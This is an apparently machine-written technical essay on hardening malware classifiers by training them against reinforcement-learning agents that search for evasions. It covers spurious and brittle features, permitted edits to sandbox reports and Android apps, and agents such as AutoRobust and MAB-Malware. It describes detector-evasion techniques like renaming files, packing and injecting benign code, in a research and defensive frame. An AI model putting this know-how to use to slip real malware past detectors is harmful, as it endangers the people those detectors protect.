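# Reinforcement learning for hardening classifiers against evasion: finding the spurious and brittle features a model relies on and training them away

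## Background: evasion, unreliable features and adversarial training

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, or malware and harmless files. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on inputs that resemble those examples and much less accurate on inputs that somebody has altered on purpose. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) studies a malware detector that is part of a commercial antivirus product. The detector classifies a program using a report of what it did during a short run in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching suspicious software. The report lists the files the program opened, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up. The detector correctly labelled 99.0 percent of programs held back from training, but an automated attacker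 allowed up to 1,000 edits per report got 73.8 percent of the malware past it, often with as few as ten edits. In one printed example, the edits only renamed files and folders and added one mutex (a lock that programs use to coordinate with each other), and the malware would have worked as before.

Hardening a classifier by reinforcement learning means training it on such attacks. The defender first lists the changes an attacker could make without breaking the program. A reinforcement learning agent, software that learns by trial and error, then looks for combinations of those changes that fool the classifier. The defender adds the altered reports to the training data with their correct label, "malware", and retrains the classifier. A fresh agent attacks the retrained classifier, and the cycle repeats until the agents stop succeeding, which took at most fifteen rounds in the antivirus study.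 The defender hopes that training on malware with arbitrary file names will stop the classifier from relying on file names.

### Evasion and how to measure it

Evasion is changing an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it even though its true class stays the same. The attacker does not alter the training data or the classifier. Clean accuracy, which test results usually report, is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a particular attacker. The figure means very little without a description of that attacker, because one with more time or more kinds of edit will usually lower it.

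Security papers often instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the attacker then causes the model to misclassify within a budget, the maximum number of changes allowed per input. In the antivirus study, the attack success rate rose from 73.8 to 80.2 percent when the budget increased from 1,000 to 2,000 edits.

A classifier can be 99 percent accurate on clean data even though 80 percent of attacks on it succeed. Test data normally come from the same source as training data, so any regularity in the training data also holds in the test data, including regularities that an attacker can quickly undo.

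### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this into formulas. Take inputs $x$ with labels $y$ of either $+1$ or $-1$, drawn from a distribution $D$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label on average:

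$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho$$

Now let an attacker change $x$ by some $\delta$ from a set $\Delta(x)$ of allowed changes. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

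Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose half of all programs are malware ($y=+1$), and let $f$ be $+1$ when a report contains a file name of a suspicious type and $-1$ when it doesn't. If 90 percent of malware and 10 percent of harmless programs have such a name, the first expectation is 0.8, which makes $f$ an excellent feature. Now allow malware authors to rename files. Every malicious report can get $f=-1$, so the malicious half contributes $-0.5$. Nobody is disguising harmless programs, and that half still contributes $+0.4$. The total is $-0.1$: under attack the feature does slightly worse than nothing. (The plus sign in $x+\delta$ suits images, where a change is a small number added to each pixel. For programs it stands for "the report after the edit".)

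Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two sorts of feature. It adjusts the classifier to minimise a loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are on the training data, and any useful feature helps to lower that loss. To test this on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, all the new labels looked wrong. Yet a classifier trained on these images reached good accuracy on unaltered test images, so the faint patterns in the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust classifier used, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier.

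The second result has held up less well than the first. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments and found the same basic pattern. But against an attacker who could shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the classifier trained on rebuilt images had 2.0 percent robust accuracy, compared with 61.6 percent for one trained directly against attacks. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that survive in the rebuilt images.

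They also found evasions, which they call adversarial bugs, that seem to exploit no feature of the data. These are blind spots of one particular trained network that other networks of the same design don't share. When they built such evasions deliberately, random flips, crops and colour shifts restored the correct label in about 86 percent of cases, compared with under 5 percent for ordinary evasions. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in a footnote. The finding makes it harder to identify a classifier's weaknesses from its failures, since some successful evasions don't exploit any feature.

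### Shortcuts

The same failure can show up with no attacker present. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned position. Shape or the number of white pixels would also have separated the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, so no test on pictures with the old layout could have shown which rule the network was using.

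Another example is a medical classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there to predict pneumonia.

Security data often contain spurious correlations that attackers can exploit. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe an intrusion detector trained on attacks that come mostly from one network region. The detector may learn to recognize that region's IP addresses instead of the attacks themselves. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found spurious correlations in 20 percent of them.

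In malware classification, the best-known suspected unreliable feature is packing, the compression or encryption of a program's contents, which malware writers use to hide code and ordinary companies use to protect it. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, extracted the features that a malware classifier relied on most and inspected them by hand. About 85 to 90 percent were traces of packing, file metadata or stray text strings, with no bearing on malicious behaviour. This is partly due to their data set, which contains no unpacked malware, so in five of their six training mixtures being unpacked was a perfect sign of a harmless program. In the sixth, every program was packed, which removed that clue, but the top features were still mostly artifacts.

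### Spurious is not the same as brittle

These examples show two different faults that much of the literature does not distinguish. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes an input belong to its class. A brittle feature is one that an adversary can change without changing the input's true class, whether or not the feature is spurious. A shortcut is a spurious or brittle feature that a trained model relies on. (Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the decision rule, but the difference is small.) The model's reliance matters because data usually contain more misleading correlations than any one model picks up. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, therefore first lists the suspicious correlations in the data and then tests which of them the trained model uses.

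| | The attacker can change it (brittle) | The attacker cannot change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Spurious** | File names in a sandbox report | The background of a photograph, if the attacker may shift each pixel only slightly |
| **Causal** | The word "not" in a negative review, which a paraphrase can drop | A system function that the malware must call to do its work |

People tend to forget the lower left cell. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, a 2022 analysis of text classifiers, points out that "not" helps cause a sentence's sentiment but never determines it alone. A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of negative sentiment has learned something true, but an attacker can still remove that signal by writing "poor" instead of "not good".

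Malware detectors provide many examples of spurious features. A Windows program file opens with a header kept only for compatibility with DOS, and it has unused padding, called slack bytes, between its sections. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two neural detectors relied on each part of the file. For harmless programs, slack bytes accounted for 26 percent of the total in one detector and 41 percent in the other, compared with 54 and 48 percent for executable code. For malware, the slack share was only about 10 percent. The sample was small, at 420 programs, but the share for unused padding should be close to zero.

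A feature's column depends on the attacker. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues do not let their agent replace the names of system functions, since that might break the program, or remove any entry from a report, since that would mean rewriting the source code. An attacker who owns the source code can rewrite it, so for that attacker some features in the lower right cell move to the left. A feature can also be brittle in only one direction, since adding a harmless function call is easy even where deleting a necessary one is impossible.

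Spurious features are harder to define than brittle ones. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that researchers often invoke spurious correlations without a formal definition, and the existing formal definitions have problems too. The analysis of the word "not" counts a feature as non-spurious only if it suffices for the label in every context, but concedes that nearly every feature of language might then count as spurious. Arp and colleagues add that a correlation that is spurious for one purpose may be a valid signal for another. Calling a feature spurious is therefore a judgement about the task, whereas one can check whether a feature is brittle, given a list of allowed changes.

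That difference determines which features an automated search can find. An attacker's capability set is the complete list of changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make, and a search over that set can only find features that those changes affect. It will find the features in the left column of the table, including true signals, but miss every spurious feature in the right column.

### Adversarial training as a game

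Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs altered to fool it, with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that nearly all later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $L$ for the loss and $S$ for the set of allowed changes. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the prediction as wrong as possible for a given classifier and input. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing $\theta$ so that the classifier handles even these worst cases correctly. In practice, training alternates between generating altered inputs with the attack and taking an ordinary training step on them.

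The formula is appealing because if the loss stays small for every change in $S$, no attack within $S$ works. But this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $S$, and it requires the true maximum loss, which nobody can compute for a large network. For images, Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum by projected gradient descent. The gradient of the loss shows which way to nudge each pixel to make the prediction worse. The attack takes a small step that way, returns to the allowed range if it has left it, and repeats. From 100,000 random starting points around the same image, the attack kept ending at nearly the same loss, which suggests that no other attack of this type would do much better. Their best network for handwritten digits kept over 89 percent accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small colour photographs kept 46 percent.

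*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tested adversarial training in a toy network whose builders knew which features were robust. The training dropped exactly the non-robust features, even in settings where ordinary training had kept every feature. This is the effect a defender wants, though the toy network is a very clean setting.

Adversarial training can instead increase a model's reliance on spurious features when the attacker can barely change them. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed this in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* for a linear model, which predicts by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The attacker affects this model's loss only through the term $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, the attacker's budget times a measure of the size of the weights. If the budget limits the Euclidean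 length of the change, that measure is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. A weight of 1 on a single feature has length 1, while four weights of ¼ have length ½, so spreading the weight this way halves the damage. Training therefore puts some weight on spurious features. If the budget instead limits the change to each feature separately, the measure is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 in both cases. The incentive to use spurious features then disappears unless they are on a larger scale and so harder to disturb.

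One study tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than their normally trained counterparts did. A later study, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), accepts the conclusion but reports counterexamples at smaller attack budgets, so the effect isn't universal. The incentive behind it has little to do with images, because training against an attacker encourages a classifier to rely more on the features the attacker leaves alone, some of which may be spurious.

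### Reinforcement learning, and why it fits the inner problem

Projected gradient descent needs inputs that can change by small amounts. This works for pixels but not for file names or function calls, since a program either calls a function or doesn't. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of Android malware detectors, describes a second obstacle: the step from a program to the numbers a classifier reads is neither differentiable nor invertible. Even if the gradient indicates how to change those numbers, there may be no working program that produces the new values. The inner problem for malware is therefore a search through sequences of discrete edits, without a usable gradient to guide it.

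Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for problems of this shape. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the basic picture. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it looks at the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is one run of this from a starting state to an end. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks the next action from the current state, and learning means improving the policy until the expected sum of rewards is as large as possible:

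$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0\Big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $T$ is the last step. Training a classifier is simpler, because every example comes with the right answer. Here nobody tells the agent which action was right. It gets a reward, perhaps many steps later, and has to work out which of its actions earned it. A common approach is to let the policy be a neural network that assigns a probability to each action, run many episodes, and raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected.

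The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a reward function and the probability of each next state, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

Evasion fits a Markov decision process almost without adjustment. The state is the report after the edits so far, and an action is one more permitted edit. In the simplest version, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the classifier labels the malware harmless, which ends the episode, and 0 if the budget runs out first. The next report depends only on the current one and the edit, so the Markov condition holds. If every permitted edit preserves what the program does, and the agent applies it consistently throughout the report,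 every state describes a program that could exist. The agent's policy network learns by gradients, but the agent needs only a verdict or a score from the classifier, not its gradient.

Random search and greedy search, which keeps whichever edit lowers the classifier's score most, also work without a gradient. McFadden and colleagues object that such attacks start from scratch on each new program, while a policy reuses what it learned on earlier ones. This helps a defender who needs thousands of new evasions in every round of retraining. But the agent may not find the worst allowed change, which is the one the formula calls for, so a classifier that defeats the agent may still be open to another evasion within the same capability set.

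## Which changes to an input are permitted

Before an agent can search for evasions, the defender has to specify which changes the attacker can make to an input. This is the most important choice in the method because it determines which altered inputs still count as the same input, and therefore which features the search can expose.

Enlarging the set of allowed changes, $\Delta(x)$ in the formula of Ilyas and colleagues, can lower a feature's worst-case correlation with the label but never raise it. If $\Delta(x)$ allows no changes, every useful feature is robust. If the attacker may turn the input into any other input, no feature is robust, because a feature with mean zero takes both positive and negative values, and the attacker can always pick an input with the wrong sign. Real capability sets lie between these extremes, so whether a feature is robust depends on the set specified.

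Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, build their definition of a robust detector on the list itself. They write $P \preceq_M P'$ if some sequence of changes from the list $M$ turns program $P$ into program $P'$. Take a detector that computes a score $f$ from a program's features $\phi(P)$ and raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. It is robust if, for all programs $P$ and $P'$,

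$$P \preceq_M P' \;\text{ and }\; f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau$$

Under this definition, no permitted change switches an alarm off, and a permitted change can be any size. A size limit makes sense for pictures, because the logo in a fake bank email must still look genuine to the reader, so the sender can only alter it slightly. It makes less sense for programs, whose bytes don't have to look genuine to anyone. Malware that has doubled in size can still steal passwords. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues do set a limit, but it allows 1,000 edits to reports that average about 1,000 entries, so it restricts the attacker very little.

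### From a changed feature vector to a real program

A feature mapping $\phi$ converts each object in the problem space (a real program, text or piece of network traffic) into a point in the feature space, which is its numerical description. Drebin, a much-studied Android malware detector, represents an app as a long list of zeros and ones, each recording whether the app contains a particular permission, web address, system call or other component.

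An attacker who knows the classifier can easily work out which feature values to change, but finding a program that has the new values is hard. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. It hardly arises with images, because the gradient runs back to the pixels and the attacker can set each pixel separately. With programs, the attacker may be unable to modify their malware to produce a given feature vector, even if some other working program has that vector.

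Even a successful edit rarely changes only its target. To add one system call, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and import whatever code the call depends on, and these show up as features too. An attacker who aims for $x+\delta$ therefore ends up at

$$\phi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x+\delta+\eta$$

where $z$ is the original program, $x$ its feature vector, $\mathbf{T}$ the sequence of edits and $\eta$ the side-effect features. Side effects follow no particular direction, so they can help the attacker or hurt. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, give a small example with a linear model and three features. Hiding the second feature looks like the best move, but the edit that hides it also adds the third feature, whose weight cancels the gain. A less promising edit lowers the malware score by 0.5.

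Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about how changes to a program relate to changes in its feature vector. A real program can evade the classifier only if some change to the feature vector, within the limits of the domain, also fools it. The converse holds if, for every such change, the attacker can make a valid edit that produces exactly that vector. This condition is often met for images but rarely for malware. A defender who shows that no allowed vector fools the classifier therefore doesn't need to search for programs that evade it, but one who finds a vector that does fool it still knows little about whether real malware can.

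They also considered it generally infeasible to compute side effects in advance. Scano and colleagues did so for Drebin with simple string matching, building a matrix that records whether each edit switches each feature on, switches it off or leaves it unchanged. This worked because a Drebin feature corresponds to something that can be found in the app by name, which isn't true of every detector's features.

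A reinforcement learning agent chooses edits to a program rather than a target feature vector, so it avoids the inverse problem of finding a program that matches the vector. The difficulty is then making sure that the permitted edits produce working programs.

### Four constraints on an edit

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone designing such an attack should specify, including available transformations and preserved semantics. The available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. For example, an attacker might be able to add code but not remove it. Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. Because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, the definition relies on a set of tests, and the original and altered programs must give the same result on every one.

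Plausibility means that a person inspecting the altered object would take it for an ordinary object of its kind, and checking this usually requires a human. Robustness to preprocessing means that the edit survives any clean-up the defender might run first, such as deleting code that never executes. Formally, $\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{T}(z))=\mathbf{T}(z)$ for every clean-up step $\mathbf{A}$ that the attacker expects. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts" and keep the other three in a longer version of the paper, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*.

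Scano and colleagues agree that edits must be feasible and preserve behaviour, but they would not require edits to be plausible or to survive a clean-up. In their view, plausibility is unnecessary because the attacker has to get past a detector, not fool a human analyst. They also know of no machine-learning malware detector that cleans up its inputs, and dead code is hard to find reliably.

There is a further reason to relax the clean-up requirement when the goal is hardening. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that the properties a clean-up destroys often belong to fragile or spurious features, and they advise attackers not to depend on such features. A defender wants to find them. For example, an earlier attack on detectors of malicious PDFs revealed that the presence of font objects was a critical feature, though it has no bearing on whether a file is malicious. A search restricted to edits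 that survive every clean-up could easily have missed this feature.

### A capability set for sandbox reports

AutoRobust, the system that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built to harden the antivirus model, works on a summary of the sandbox report with 13 categories. This is its complete capability set:

| Part of the report | Add an entry | Replace an entry | Remove an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files: all, read, written, deleted (4 categories) | Yes | Yes | No |
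| Registry keys, which hold Windows settings: all, read, written, deleted (4) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executed commands | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resolved APIs, the system functions the program looked up | Yes | No | No |
| Mutexes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Services: created, started (2) | Yes | Yes | No |

Each cell is based on reasoning about how programs behave. A program can always do something extra, such as opening one more file, without disturbing what it already does. It can usually use another name for a file, a key or a mutex. The "No" cells mark edits that might break the program or require its source code.

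The summary lists each entry once within a category and in no meaningful order, so repeating an action or moving it to another point in the program doesn't change the classifier's input. A capability set therefore has to cover only edits that change the features.

"Replace" is less simple than it looks in the table, because the same name can occur in several categories. In the paper's example, a malicious program changes the firewall rules by running netsh, a Windows utility, with a command that mentions "malicious.exe". Altering the command itself could break the malware, but altering the file name is safe if the new name appears everywhere. AutoRobust therefore replaces "malicious.exe" with "hello.exe" throughout the report, which here means in the netsh command, the list of all files, the list of written files and later commands that start the program.

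If a renamed file is not renamed everywhere in the report, the report will describe a program that writes one file and then runs another that never existed. A classifier trained on such reports could learn to look for this mismatch, which no working malware would show. The rules also differ between categories. A mutex can have any name, but a file needs a valid path. A command may only be updated to match changes already made elsewhere in the report, since a random new word could make the program crash.

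### Editing the report instead of the program

A sandbox report is the output of a program, so the faithful way to test an edit would be to alter the malware, run it again and read the new report. Each run takes 150 seconds, and the agent needs a fresh report after every edit. With $m$ edits in each round of training and $i$ rounds, the time in hours is

$$T = m\cdot i\cdot\frac{150}{3600}$$

The study used 15 rounds of 50,000 to 200,000 edits each, which gives 31,250 to 125,000 hours. The study's average of 7 years is roughly what the formula gives for 100,000 edits per round. Editing the text of the report directly took about 45 hours.

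They see this as an advantage for the defender, who only needs descriptions of programs that could exist, while an attacker has to deliver a working program. But the estimate assumes the runs happen one after another. A hundred sandboxes working in parallel would cut the 62,500 hours to about 26 days. Seven years is a good reason not to run every edit, but a defender could still rerun some of them, such as those that ended in an evasion.

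The study's proof of concept intercepts system calls inside the sandbox's monitoring library and swaps the names there, keeping a table of old and new names so that later calls match. The study confirmed that the malware still worked by manually checking only a few execution traces. Nobody generated the thousands of altered programs that the training reports describe.

Implausible changes can still get through. In one of the paper's printed examples, the altered report contains a file path with about sixty nested folders named with random English words. The path is about 600 characters long, more than twice the 260 that Windows normally allows, though a program can get around that limit with a special prefix. Side effects also go unchecked. Malware that renamed its files while running would need extra code to do so, and that code would probably add its own entries to the report, such as the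 system functions it looks up. The edited reports contain the new names but not those entries.

### Adding code to Android apps

Research on Android detectors mostly uses a different kind of capability set. The attacker takes code fragments from harmless apps, along with whatever each fragment needs to be valid, and inserts them into the malware. In the version by Pierazzi and colleagues, each fragment sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs. The fragment is still part of the detector's input because the detector analyzes the app without running it.

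McFadden and colleagues give their agent, REPLICANT, fragments that earlier studies had collected. For a version of Drebin with 10,000 features, 3,143 fragments change at least one feature. This count depends on which features the classifier uses. It is 4,804 for APIGraph, which groups similar system functions together, and 1,739 for RAMDA, which uses only 379 features. As in AutoRobust, the agent trains in the feature space. The researchers computed each fragment's effect on the features beforehand, so the agent can try a fragment without rebuilding the app.

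Because the edits only add code, a feature can go from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. To lower the malware score, the agent must add features that the classifier treats as signs of a harmless app, so it can find the ones that are wrongly treated that way. It can't find features wrongly treated as signs of malware, such as a meaningless web address, because it can't remove them from the app. An agent that renames files in a sandbox report can find both kinds of error, since it can remove a suspicious name as well as add an innocent one.

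If the permitted edits only add to a file, a detector can also be defended without searching for attacks. Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is robust to any sequence of permitted edits, however long, if those edits can never lower a feature and the detector's score never falls when a feature rises. Whether an edit can lower a feature depends on which features the detector uses. If a feature measures what share of a file's readable text is a certain character, an attacker can lower it by adding other text.

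Replacement also breaks the condition, because swapping the system function CreateFile for an equivalent one lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. A feature that counts both functions together doesn't change, so a defender who knows about the swap can choose features it doesn't affect.

### Do the altered apps still work?

Most of these studies say their edits preserve what the malware does. Pierazzi and colleagues argued that code that never runs cannot affect the rest of the app. They also ran what they called a smoke test, checking that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator. In a stricter test, Scano and colleagues ran each original app and its altered version for four minutes on a real phone, with automated taps on the screen, and recorded crashes and calls to security-relevant system functions. An altered app passed if it didn't crash, never ran the injected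 calls, and made every monitored call that the original made.

They tried this on their own tool, DroidBreaker, and on three published attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack and AdvDroidZero both transplant benign code, while ADE adds small components and disguises existing ones.

| Attack | Passed the smoke test | Ran without errors | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
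| Transplantation, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The original transplantation code built only 4 altered apps in 100 attempts against Drebin, and none of them ran. Scano and colleagues traced this to two faults. The always-false conditions clashed with the tool that inserts the code, and the inserted code included system classes that Android rejected at startup. Once both were fixed, every tested app ran, but about a third behaved differently from the original. (The table in *DroidBreaker* gives 32 matching apps and the running text gives 38.) The attack did not change the malware's own code, but the added conditions affected how the app ran, and some calls no longer happened.

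Counting broken apps as successes inflates an attack's success rate. AdvDroidZero evaded detection by Drebin with 84 percent of apps on the older of two data sets. Multiplying that figure by the share of apps that kept their behaviour gives 48 percent. This estimate is rough because it assumes that apps that evade detection are as likely to work as those that don't.

These results come from competitors who designed the test and did best on it. They attribute DroidBreaker's own four failures to the analysis tools and to apps that resist repackaging. The samples are small, and four minutes of automated tapping won't trigger everything that malware can do. Still, every app that the original transplantation code produced crashed on launch, and that result is hard to dispute.

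Edits that break the app are less of a problem for a defender than these figures suggest, because they can still expose a weakness in the classifier. Suppose a fragment evades the classifier by adding a certain web address, but the app then crashes. The classifier still relies on that address, and an attacker with better tools could add it and keep the app working. Unintended feature changes are a bigger problem. Against Drebin, the repaired transplantation attack was expected to change an average of 5.0 features per app but changed 20.7. Defenders who edit feature vectors according to such estimates would train on vectors that don't match those of real altered apps.

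### Too narrow and too wide

If the list of permitted changes is too narrow, some features go untested. DroidBreaker can change some Drebin features from 1 to 0 without access to the malware's source code, by encrypting web addresses, renaming components and calling system functions indirectly. With these edits, it needed to change only one feature on average to get past Drebin. An agent that can only add fragments never produces malware that lacks its usual signs, so the classifier never trains on such examples. McFadden and colleagues found that training protects less as attackers gain edits that the defender left out.

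Caution can also make the list of permitted changes too narrow. AutoRobust never replaces a system function, even though some have equivalents, as in the CreateFile example, so it cannot test whether the classifier's output depends on which equivalent a program uses. Adding a list of known equivalent pairs would allow some of these tests at little risk.

A list of permitted changes that is too wide causes a different problem. If the agent could delete any entry from a report, it might delete the commands and file changes through which the malware does its harm, leaving a description of a harmless program. Retraining on that report, still labelled "malware", would teach the classifier to flag harmless behaviour. Other edits produce reports that no program could generate, and training on those can be wasted effort. When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained their model on gradient-based changes,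 many of which match no real program, it stayed almost as easy to evade as before.

They conclude that a defender should train on all the feasible edits and only those. In practice, the defender will get some of them wrong. Including an infeasible edit can mislabel harmless reports as malicious, which tends to cause false alarms that an ordinary test on unaltered programs can reveal. A missing edit is harder to notice because the agent that tests the hardened classifier uses the same list of edits as the agent that trained it, so its test won't reveal the omission.

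## How the reinforcement learning agent searches for evasions

Even if the agent can choose from only 100 permitted edits to a program, there are $100^{10}$ possible sequences of ten edits. The agent can try only a tiny fraction of them, and it has to fool the classifier more often than random guessing would.

### The first agents

In *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2017) had an agent play a game against a malware detector. They wanted to summarise a detector's weaknesses automatically and to generate evasive malware for retraining it. Each game began with one malicious Windows program. Each move changed the file, and the agent won if the detector then labelled it harmless.

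The state was a list of 2,350 numbers describing the file, such as the sizes of its sections and how often each byte value occurred. The agent had about ten kinds of move, including renaming a section and packing the file. It chose the kind of move, but details such as a section's new name were picked at random. This kept the list of moves short, but it also meant that the same move could work in one game and fail in the next. A win earned 10 points and anything else earned 0. The game ended after twenty moves if the agent hadn't won.

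The 2017 agent used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward each possible move will eventually lead to, and the agent favours moves with high estimates. On 200 malicious programs kept back from training, it got 16 percent past the detector, and random moves got 13 percent past. In a follow-up, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, cut the limit to ten moves and switched to an actor-critic agent. This type has one network that picks the moves (the actor) and another that predicts the reward to come (the critic). They trained a separate agent on each of four collections of malware:

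| Malware | Evasion rate, trained agent | Evasion rate, random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a virus family | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, a family of adware | 19% | 18% |

The agent did better in every test, but by at most 3 percentage points. With at most 200 programs per test, the standard error of such a difference is 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain any of these results. When the agent succeeded, it needed slightly fewer moves, for example a median of 4 instead of 5.5 on Virut.

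Although learning had added little, the game's permitted moves still exposed a weakness in the detector. In three of the four collections, packing was the most common successful move for both the agent and random play.

### AutoRobust: what, where and how

The agent that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built for sandbox reports uses 32 numbers from inside the classifier as its state. The classifier's neural network condenses each report into these numbers, and its final layers compute the verdict from them alone. A defender can easily provide the numbers to the agent, though an outside attacker usually couldn't get them.

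The summary doesn't record which entries the agent has already edited, and the same edit could affect two reports differently even if their summaries contain the same 32 numbers. The next state therefore depends on information the agent can't observe, which violates the Markov condition.

At each step the agent makes three choices at once:

- **What to do:** add an entry, replace one, or replace whichever entry an explanation tool picks out as most important to the verdict.
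- **Where to do it:** one of the report's 13 categories.
- **How to write the new text:** random characters, an English word, a word common in harmless reports, or a mixture.

That makes 3 × 13 × 4 = 156 combinations but at most 117 distinct actions, because the "how" choice makes no difference when adding an entry, which always comes from the entries found in harmless reports. Eight of these actions would replace the name of a system function, which the rules forbid. The software blocks forbidden actions, and in some runs the agent also lost points for trying them. Splitting the decision into three parts keeps the policy small, since it needs only 3 + 13 + 4 = 20 output probabilities instead of 156.

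The agent earns a reward whenever an edit lowers the report's malware score. If $p_t$ is the score after $t$ edits, the rewards over an episode of $T$ edits add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_t-p_{t+1})=p_0-p_T$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the agent can't collect extra reward by pushing the score up and bringing it down again. This is only approximately true because later rewards are discounted. An episode ends when the report evades detection or after 1,000 to 2,000 edits, depending on the run. With a 1,000-edit limit, an agent that always failed would attempt only 50 reports in a training run of 50,000 edits.

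### MAB-Malware: a search without a state

In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) removed the state from the learning problem. They argued that most edits to a Windows program are independent. For example, renaming a section and deleting debugging information produce the same file in either order. Most of their evasions also needed only one or two edits. An agent that examines the whole file before every edit therefore has to learn a lot that doesn't help it evade detection.

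In *Binary Black-Box Attacks Against Static Malware Detectors with Reinforcement Learning*, Ebrahimi, Pacheco and colleagues instead kept the state and adapted an actor-critic algorithm designed for very large state spaces, arguing that a 2-kilobyte edit alone allows at least $16^{2048}$ different files. They report significantly higher evasion rates than earlier agents achieved.

Without a state, the search becomes a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler with a limited number of coins faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, and must choose between playing the best machine so far and trying others that might pay more. In MAB-Malware, each machine is an edit with specific content, such as renaming a section to a particular name. Anderson and colleagues' agent chose the content at random, so it couldn't reuse a name that had worked.

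The algorithm uses Thompson sampling to choose which machine to play. For each machine, it keeps a Beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$, which describes how likely each payout rate between 0 and 1 is, given the results so far. A success adds 1 to $\alpha$, a failure adds 1 to $\beta$, and the mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A new machine starts at $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, where every payout rate is equally likely. At each step, the algorithm draws one random number from each machine's distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw.

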